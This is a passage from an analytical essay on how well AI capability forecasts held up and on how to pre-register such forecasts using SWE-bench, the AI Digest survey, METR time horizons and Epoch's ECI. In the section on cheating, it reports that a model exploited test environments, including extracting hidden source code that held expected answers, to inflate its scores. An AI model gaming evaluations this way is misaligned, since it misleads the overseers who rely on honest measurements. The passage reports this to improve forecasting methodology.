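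GPT-4 had been public for over a year by then, so that match is a hindcast rather than a forecast. Ruan and colleagues acknowledged the difference by pre-registering their fitted curves and promising to report how accurate the curves were on future models. Accuracy on those models is the real test of the method, because they could not have influenced the curves.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made forecasts that anyone can now check. They first compared six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and using it to predict the scores of newer ones. They chose the method that came second, which had a typical error of about ten percentage points but needed data that were available for nearly all leading models. It uses a straight line to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people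 pick the better of two models' answers, from the model's release date. It then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score.

They published two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, as it would stand in January 2026. With their own simple harness, the best model would solve 54%, and with the best harness available it would solve 87%. (Their list of contributions gives 55% and 85%, a small example of how one forecast can end up in two versions.)

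The best score at the time was 80.9%, from November 2025, according to the company-reported results in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, so the 87% forecast was about six points too high. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reported a top score of 76.8% on a leaderboard that runs every model in the same minimal harness, so the 54% forecast was about 23 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues' biggest mistake was overestimating how much a model would depend on a better harness. They had expected the best harness to add 33 points, but by early 2026 it added only about four.

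Part of the 23-point miss may come from differences between the two simple harnesses. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that Epoch changed its harness and token limits on 12 February 2026 and scores rose significantly as a result. A forecast for "early 2026" could have been resolved using scores from before or after that change.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the best systems would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, at 93.9%. The forecast was off by only a month, although an interval nearly two years wide would have been hard to miss. For simple harnesses, they expected 90% in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% with a simple harness on 1 September 2026, so systems reached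 90% at least 16 months earlier than forecast.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The record with the most forecasters comes from a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results with the organisers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
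|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a strong expert solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

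Two of the five median forecasts were almost exact. The other three were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch suggests that some people underestimated Cybench because they didn't extend the existing trend, and others because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

The FrontierMath median is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, which was already higher than the median forecast at that point for the end of the following year. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made after it were about 10 points too high. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 had answered before and 275 after. The overall median of 40% therefore depended on how many people answered before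 the announcement and how many after.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast three of these benchmarks for almost the same date, so their trend lines can be compared with the crowd's forecasts. The trend gave 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench, while the crowd gave 88% and 62%. On both, the crowd missed in the same direction as the trend and by a similar amount. On RE-Bench, the crowd's forecast of 1.1 was much closer to the result than the trend's 0.73, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their figure was probably too low because METR had made little effort to improve the models' performance.

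The organisers also asked whether each of OpenAI's risk ratings would rise. At the time, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas.

| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Not scored |
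| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

Many forecasters thought models would struggle to help experts invent new kinds of threat. They may have been right, but the rating could also rise if a model gave novices meaningful help, and Epoch thinks GPT-5.2 did.

The last two questions were about revenue and public opinion. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The crowd also expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to 0.625%.

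### How fixed questions slipped

The organisers wrote careful questions and posted them online before the answers existed, but nearly every question needed a judgement that nobody had planned for.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question about persuasion had no answer. It also replaced the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats with a narrower one for biology and chemistry. The following month, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) told readers in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the CBRN question would therefore resolve as ambiguous, but the final table lists it as a yes. The crowd's median forecast has an average Brier score of 0.28 on the cybersecurity and autonomy questions alone. Including the CBRN question raises the average to 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 from always answering 50%.

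Some of the starting values were also inaccurate. The organisers told forecasters that the best Cybench score was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. They updated the SWE-bench Verified figure after o3 appeared, and several forecasters reasoned from its score of about 72%. Binksmith and colleagues later explained that this score came from the best of five attempts, while the question allowed only one. By their count, the best valid score in December was 62%. Starting ten points too high may explain some of the crowd's overestimate.

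The revenue baseline of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the later baseline. If forecasters multiplied from the baseline they were given, as their comments suggest, the outdated figure accounts for about two fifths of the miss. The rest comes from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

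The RE-Bench question specified all seven tasks, but the 1.13 is an average over only five. Scores of 0.6 on each of the other two would have made the seven-task average 0.98, while scores of 1.5 would have made it 1.24. A question with a threshold of 1, the level of a strong expert solution, could therefore have resolved either way. The Cybench result also omits one of the 40 tasks, but that makes little difference.

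Epoch first reported an OSWorld score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the crowd's error from about 6 points to about 13. The computer science students who set the human baseline had averaged 72.4%, so the correction would have changed the answer to a question about whether AI would match them by the end of the year from no to yes. OSWorld's developers had also changed most of the tasks in July, so the score at the end of 2025 isn't strictly comparable with the one at the start.

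The survey still has value despite these problems. The Cybench and revenue misses are so large that they would remain misses after any reasonable correction. Small changes in the rules, however, would turn the near-perfect medians into ordinary errors.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, in April 2025. The scenario makes numerical predictions for specific dates, so readers can compare it with events as they happen. In early 2026 the group graded the predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. It later put the figure at about 75%.

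The percentage compares the actual speed of progress with the speed the scenario predicted. The group gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 1 means progress was on schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast, and then combined the multipliers. For example, if the scenario allows an indicator six months to reach a given level and it takes eight, the multiplier is 0.75.

A multiplier depends on the start date used to calculate it. In the scenario, coding agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best company-reported score didn't pass 85% until April 2026. Measured from the scenario's publication, the expected time was about three months and the actual time about twelve, which gives a multiplier of about 0.25. Measured from the start of 2025, the times were six months and fifteen and a half, which gives about 0.4. An average over several indicators hides the choice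 of start date, and it also depends on which indicators the scenario included.

The revision from 65% to 75% moves the scenario's dates by months. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take about 35 months, until March 2028, and at 75% about 31 months, until November 2027. These dates assume that the ratio stays constant, which is doubtful because the scenario's main claim is that progress will accelerate.

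The AI Futures Project graded its own work, using a scoring method it chose after the fact. The grade went against the scenario, so there is less reason to suspect flattery. A harder problem is that a scenario describes one path rather than a range. Epoch notes that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, once had a median date of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence. Someone who thinks a scenario is faster than the most likely course shouldn't be surprised when progress runs at two thirds of the scenario's speed. As with the doomsday equation, the meaning of the grade depends on whether readers treat *AI 2027* as a forecast or as an illustration.

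### Do the errors point in one direction?

The records from 2021 and 2022 mostly support the common claim that forecasters underestimate AI, as do the survey's results for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. But the crowd overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and Steinhardt's first forecasters overestimated performance on altered images.

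Older forecasts do not fit the pattern either. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed AI questions that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned in 2019. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

These forecasts also provide fewer independent results than the number of questions suggests. Steinhardt's forecasters and the superforecasters in the tournament did not anticipate Minerva's jump on MATH. In their first round, the superforecasters had put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% by 2024. The arrival of reasoning models explains much of what surprised people in 2025. Two advances therefore account for many of the underestimates, and two surprises in the same direction are weak evidence of a lasting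 bias.

If the errors did become more balanced between 2022 and 2025, forecasters may have learned. One participant in the tournament cited the MATH result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress!" But the later survey also had different participants, half of whom expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Replacing cautious forecasters with bold ones would produce the same change even if no one had learned anything. Asking the same people the same questions every year could separate the two explanations, and the Forecasting Research Institute has announced a panel that will do this for AI.

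### Benchmarks and effects in the world

In the 2025 survey, the crowd underestimated revenue by a factor of 1.9 and overestimated public concern by a factor of 3.2. Its benchmark forecasts look much more accurate, but the comparison isn't quite fair because benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, while revenue has no upper limit.

The ranges people gave are a fairer test. Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, and the average was 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected. The figure was 73% for public concern and only 58% for revenue, where people were overconfident.

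This supports Epoch's view that effects in the world are harder to forecast, perhaps because there is less good data to extend. But the evidence covers only two indicators, and more than a hundred people missing the same revenue figure counts as only one event. The two errors also have opposite implications for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that models grow more impressive as fast as optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as sceptics expect. Slow growth in public concern might fit his argument, but revenue does not, since it grew faster than even this optimistic group predicted.

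Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. On Planned Obsolescence she reports that she was too high on nearly every benchmark and forecast revenue of only $17 billion. She counted the revenue forecast as a miss. She first thought she had misread the question as asking about revenue for the whole year, which did come close to $17 billion, but then remembered that she had multiplied the survey's baseline.

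### Who forecasts, and which forecasts get counted

The 421 respondents were volunteers, mostly from AI Digest's newsletter and social media followers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their good benchmark forecasts are weak evidence of how well AI researchers or the public would have done.

The results also don't show that the forecasters' longer-term views are right, since people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the crowd was about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which would naively suggest that AI is on track for 2030. But people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the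 difference was well within chance. In the Persuasion Tournament, short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

The rankings need similar care, because entrants could choose whether to show their names. Three members of the AI Futures Project's staff did impressively, coming 10th, 16th and 41st of 413, but any colleagues who did badly could have stayed anonymous. Lifland also took part, and kept his entry anonymous because he ruled on how the questions resolved. Steinhardt makes a related point, that the experts who register a forecast may be the ones most likely to be right.

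Unresolved questions create a subtler bias. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if it happens, so counting the results before then makes forecasters look too cautious. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions commissioned in 2019 had clear answers. The Persuasion Tournament still has 134 open questions, and many of those with a 2030 deadline cannot resolve as no until then.

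Cotra's median forecast for the best ECI score in 2026 was 169, when the best score was 154. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September, so the forecast looks close with several weeks left in the year. She also forecast that the three companies would have $110 billion in revenue, with a 60% chance of between $60 billion and $300 billion. She forecast a METR time horizon of 24 hours and warned that METR would need new tasks to measure one that long.

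## What must a pre-registered forecast of AI capability specify?

Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon specifies an indicator, a threshold and a year, but it can still be judged right or wrong on the same evidence. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published three estimates of its 50% time horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differ only in how METR treated the model's cheating. A forecast of AI capability has to specify in advance how cheating will be treated, and settle several other questions that caused problems in 2026.

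### Cheating

METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or doing something the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
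| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or 13 months at the fastest rate METR gave in January. Counting cheating as failure gives a model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes all the data on several long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the figures robust. Judging from other benchmarks, it thinks Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. Epoch AI gives Sol an ECI score of 161.1, slightly below the 162.5 of Claude Fable 5, which came out a month earlier.

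A forecaster can adopt METR's standard rule and add that the result counts as unclear if another treatment would reverse it. For Sol, a forecast of at least eight hours would then be right, because all three estimates are above eight. The result for a forecast of 24 hours would be unclear.

### Harness and budget

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context (the text it can draw on at any moment). Both scores date from the same day in September, so whether a forecast that AI would pass 90% had come true by then depended on the harness.

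The forecast should name one harness and its version. The standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies, is better for measuring a trend. For estimating what AI can do at its best, the non-standard one is probably better, since a company or a criminal can also choose a harness. If the tester has replaced the named harness by the deadline, the natural fallback is whichever harness the tester then uses to compare companies.

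Spending matters in the same way. The company Artificial Analysis ranks models by a composite score, on which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 in September. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Astra cost an average of $3.26 a task and Fable $7.63. If a forecast limited spending to $5 a task, only Astra's score would count.

Companies also choose the effort settings for their models. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Astra ran at a setting called "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum. OpenAI had also cut its standard prices by 20%. Because price changes affect how much work a budget covers, a spending limit needs a date for the prices, most simply the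 day of the test. A forecast with a spending limit should exclude the score of any run whose cost is unpublished.

### New versions and retired tests

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark (announcement reposted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% of those in the hardest tier had been faulty. Before using the old scores in the ECI, Epoch divides them by the highest possible score. That was 57% in Tiers 1 to 3, so an old score of 40% becomes about 70%.

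A forecast that AI would pass 60% on the old, uncorrected Tiers 1 to 3 could hardly have come true, however good the models became. Respondents to the 2025 survey were forecasting scores on that uncorrected test, and their median of 40% was almost exact, but the models were better at mathematics than the score suggested.

Artificial Analysis went through three versions of its index in about a week in September.

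| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

The company had dropped a test that models had mastered, added harder ones and more than doubled the share of private tests. These changes were reasonable, but they meant that a forecast that Fable 5.1 would lead the index, which was correct at the start of the week, was wrong by the end of it, even though neither model had changed.

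The simplest rule is to use the version of the test that existed at registration for as long as the tester still runs it. After that, the forecaster can use the new version if the tester publishes a conversion between the two, as Epoch did for FrontierMath. Without a conversion, the old threshold has no meaning on the new version.

A benchmark can also lose credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems are 16% of the full set of 500, so a model needed to pass some faulty tests to reach 90%. Anthropic nevertheless reported 93.9% two months later, and Epoch still listed the benchmark among the ECI's inputs in September. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 90% was therefore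 easy to score, but it could not have been scored if their resolution rule had accepted only OpenAI's reports.

A forecaster can name a second source in case the first stops publishing results, and give a separate probability that the test will be retired before anyone reaches the threshold.

### The top of the scale

METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. The Decoder gives the reason: only five of its 228 tasks take that long.

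Tasks were already scarce at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take a person one to two hours, but METR put its 50% time horizon at 59 minutes because it fits one curve to all the results, and the model had failed every task of two to four hours (about six, mostly hacking puzzles). Since the subjects of the tasks are public, a company could also raise its result by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

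A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves give the same exponential trend. That is reassuring for forecasts of the trend, but whether a threshold has been crossed depends on the value for a single model, which one or two tasks can shift substantially. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The ECI has no maximum score, but a model can be too strong to be scored. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. Models pass through that range quickly. On ARC-AGI, an older relative of ARC-AGI-3, a rise from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points, which is 11 months at the present pace and less than six months at twice the pace. On WeirdML, it takes about 35 points. The index can measure a doubling of the pace only if Epoch keeps finding harder benchmarks.

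Cancelling a forecast whenever the indicator reaches its ceiling would be a mistake, because indicators reach their ceilings mainly when progress has been fast, so cancelling would remove correct forecasts of fast progress. A lower bound can settle some of these forecasts. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which confirms a forecast of 12 hours but doesn't resolve one of 24 hours.

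### Revised scores

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, then revised it to 5 hours 20 minutes in the January 2026 update. In March, METR changed its calculation again, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 16 minutes. Although the model hadn't changed, its estimated time horizon was first below a five-hour threshold, then above it, then perhaps below it again.

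The order of models on the ECI can change too. In the edition of the table that ends in December 2025, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.2 two points below Gemini 3 Pro, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was a quarter of a point ahead. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so new results for other models can change an old model's score. Epoch also replaced the statistical method behind the index in November, according to its *Our latest work*.

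Epoch AI has also removed some early data from its index. It now leaves out models released before 2023 because the data are sparse, but those models set four of the 17 record scores behind the April 2024 break. Epoch had advised caution about those early scores when it announced the break. Its September page instead compares 14 points a year for reasoning models with 6 for the others, a ratio of 2.3, whereas the earlier analysis found 1.85. A forecast that progress would stay at twice its pre-2024 pace would no longer have the same baseline.

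A forecast about a simple threshold can treat the first score published after the deadline as final. A forecast about a slope should use scores from a single edition, including those for the baseline, because combining old scores from one edition with new scores from another can by itself create a bend in the trend.

### Which model, and which date?

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Mythos scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific work, and the two rival models it was compared with scored below 70%. A forecast that a public model would pass 70% may therefore depend on whether Mythos counts as public. An earlier version,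 Mythos 5, was even harder to classify, because The Decoder described it in June as both recently released and blocked by the US government.

Safeguards can affect the score too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, after the company switched off its production safeguards. The version customers use would probably refuse much of that test.

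Under one workable definition, a model is public from the first day that people outside the company can buy or apply for access, whatever happens to it later. Internal models need a separate forecast because including them can change the answer, as it did in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

The forecast must also specify which date it uses. METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, but Epoch gives the model's release date as 9 July. If the deadline is 30 June, Sol counts only if the forecast uses the date of measurement rather than the release date.

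Even release dates change between editions. The estimate of an April 2024 break relied on a record of 132.3 by Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch had dated to May 2024. The September 2026 table splits that model into two versions. The May version scores 127.2, and the one that scores 132.7 came out in late September 2024, too late to set a record. Replacing the misdated record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June, with everything else unchanged, moves the fitted break about three weeks later and raises the slope ratio from 1.85 to about 2. The acceleration still appears after this correction, but a forecast that required a ratio of at least 1.9 would change from wrong to right.

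### Who measures, and what if nobody does?

METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. Forecasters therefore can't assume that an unfavourable result will always be published.

Developers' own figures have a different problem, which is that companies may pick scores that flatter their models. Epoch AI acknowledges this and tries to limit it by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. In OpenAI's November comparison, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine that involved a substitute model. The exclusion probably mattered little, since Fable would have needed to score about 75 points higher on those nine tasks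 than on the others to catch up with Astra. Readers could check this only because the number of missing tasks was public.

A forecast can therefore rank its sources, with an independent tester first and the developer second. It also needs a waiting period for late scores, perhaps 90 days after the deadline. If no score appears by then, the forecaster can't assume failure, since a company may have kept its best model away from testers. It is better to include "no score" as a possible outcome from the start and give it a probability. The forecast should also say whether scores count when the tester publishes them but won't stand behind them, as happened with Sol.

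### A complete registration

Suppose someone claims that the pace of AI progress will double from 1 December 2026. The ECI is a reasonable indicator for this claim because Epoch intends equal gains to mean equal progress anywhere on the scale, although Lewis doubts that any capability scale can have this property.

A forecast must first specify the old pace. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put it at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. Twice the old pace could therefore mean from 26 to 36 points a year. The September 2026 table lists 13 record scores by reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A straight line through them rises by 14.2 points a year and reaches 168.7 on 1 December 2026. The records typically lie about 1.2 points from the line.

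The forecast must also specify the shape of the baseline curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four kinds of curve fit METR's existing time-horizon data equally well. One predicts that the horizon will reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, and another predicts between mid-2028 and early 2032. A forecaster who didn't choose a curve in advance could call the same future score either an acceleration or a continuation of the trend.

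A forecast that starts from the trend line depends much less on its registration date than one that starts from the latest record. A record-setting model often scores a little above the trend, and its record then stays fixed while the trend rises. GPT-6 Astra's 167 was about 1.7 points above the line at its release in early September. If no newer model had beaten it, the same score would have been 1.7 points below the line on 1 December. That is a shift of 3.4 points, about a quarter of a year's progress. The line is steadier because it averages over 13 models. Adding Astra to the fit raises the line's value for December 2026 by only about half a point.

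| On 1 December 2027 | Best ECI score |
|---|---|
| Old pace continues (14.2 points a year) | 182.9 |
| Halfway between the two | 190.0 |
| Pace doubles (28.4 points a year) | 197.1 |

When the ECI began, a five-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, the horizon would grow about 7-fold in the year at the old pace and about 50-fold at the doubled pace.

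The decision value is 190, but a score close to it should be treated as inconclusive. The scatter in the records and the error from extending the line another year together give a typical error of just under two points, and Epoch's 90% intervals for the leading models extend about three points either way. With a margin of three points, a score of 193 or more counts as a doubling and one of 187 or less does not.

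Records have come about 53 days apart on average, so on a randomly chosen day the latest one is about a month old. At the doubled pace, the trend would have risen by more than two points in that month, so a true doubling could appear to fall just short. To correct for this, the registration below compares the last record with the old line on the day the record-setting model came out. The difference is the model's *lead*.

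| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 December 2026, the best public ECI score rises twice as fast as before |
| Source | Epoch AI's ECI table as it stands on 1 March 2028 |
| Baseline | A least-squares line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models in the September 2026 table |
| Models that count | Any model with an ECI score that outsiders could buy or apply for by 30 November 2027; versions of one model that differ only in safeguards count once |
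| Date of a model | The release date in Epoch's table |
| Harness, spending and cheating | Epoch's choices stand, including its use of each model's highest score across settings; no spending limit |
| Measure | The lead of the last record set by 30 November 2027; if that record is over 120 days old, compare it with the line on 30 November instead |
| Doubled | A lead of 10 points or more |
| Not doubled | A lead of 4 points or less |
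| Unclear | Anything in between |
| Revisions | Refit the baseline with the scores in the March 2028 table; if Epoch changes the scale, convert the 10 and the 4 in proportion to the baseline slope |
| Ceiling | If Epoch states that a model is too strong for its tests, "not doubled" becomes "unclear" |
| No table | If Epoch has stopped publishing the index, the result is "no score" |
| Probabilities | Doubled 10%, unclear 25%, not doubled 60%, no score 5% |
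| Scoring | Logarithmic score over the four outcomes |
| Judge | A named person other than the forecaster, who runs the calculation and publishes it |

The probabilities are only an example. Because "unclear" has its own probability, the forecaster can't use it to excuse a wrong forecast, and someone who expects a mild acceleration can say so. If the pace rises by 30%, the lead after a year will be about four points, on the edge of the unclear range. A single jump of nearly six points, as large as Mythos Preview's on Anthropic's index, would also count as unclear.

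If the old pace continues and the records scatter as they have so far, the lead would exceed four points about 3% of the time and almost never reach ten. If the pace truly doubled, the lead would fall short of ten points about 10% of the time. Both error rates are probably somewhat too low, since models that share a new technique can all be above the line together. Ho and colleagues' method would detect a doubling much sooner, but with far more false alarms.

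The registration covers only the index. In November, Epoch tested six models on its own staff's work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Someone who wants to forecast useful work would need a second registration with a different indicator.

### The same claim as a turning point

A turning-point forecast must specify when the slope will change and by how much. For example, a forecaster could write, "The best public ECI score will turn upwards between 1 December 2026 and 31 May 2027, and will then rise at least 1.5 times as fast as before." The threshold is 1.5 rather than 2 to allow for error in measuring an expected doubling.

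The uncertainty in a turn's date grows with the scatter of the scores around the fitted lines and shrinks as the change in slope gets larger. Epoch's 90% interval for the April 2024 break was 17 months wide, but the slope changed by only about 7 points a year then, and the scores lay about 3.3 points from the fitted lines. If the slope doubles from 14.2 points a year and the scatter stays at its recent 1.2 points, the interval should be about three months wide, which would locate the turn to within six months.

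The test needs data from well after the last possible date for the bend, so it can use models released up to 31 May 2028 and the table as it stands on 1 September 2028. The judge fits a line with one bend, trying every date from 1 June 2026 to 30 November 2027, a range that extends six months beyond the forecast interval on both sides. If the judge tried only dates inside the interval, the best date would always fall there. The judge sets the threshold for T by simulation, as Beaulieu and colleagues did.

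| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Turn as forecast | T passes the bar, the slope ratio is at least 1.5 and the best date is inside the interval |
| Turn at another time | The same, but the best date is outside the interval |
| No turn | The whole 90% interval for the slope ratio is below 1.5 |
| Unclear | Anything else |

A slowdown does not count as a turn, because the forecast was for faster progress. A single jump can look like a bend, so the bent line must also fit better than two parallel lines with a step between them. If it doesn't, the result is unclear.

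A real acceleration might be gradual, as Ho and colleagues point out. Suppose the pace climbs evenly from 14.2 to 28.4 points a year over 2027 and then stays there. The trend lines from before and after the climb would meet at the beginning of July, a month after the forecast interval ends, so the forecaster would score a turn at another time even though the acceleration had begun in January. A forecaster who expects a gradual change should therefore put the interval around the middle of the climb.
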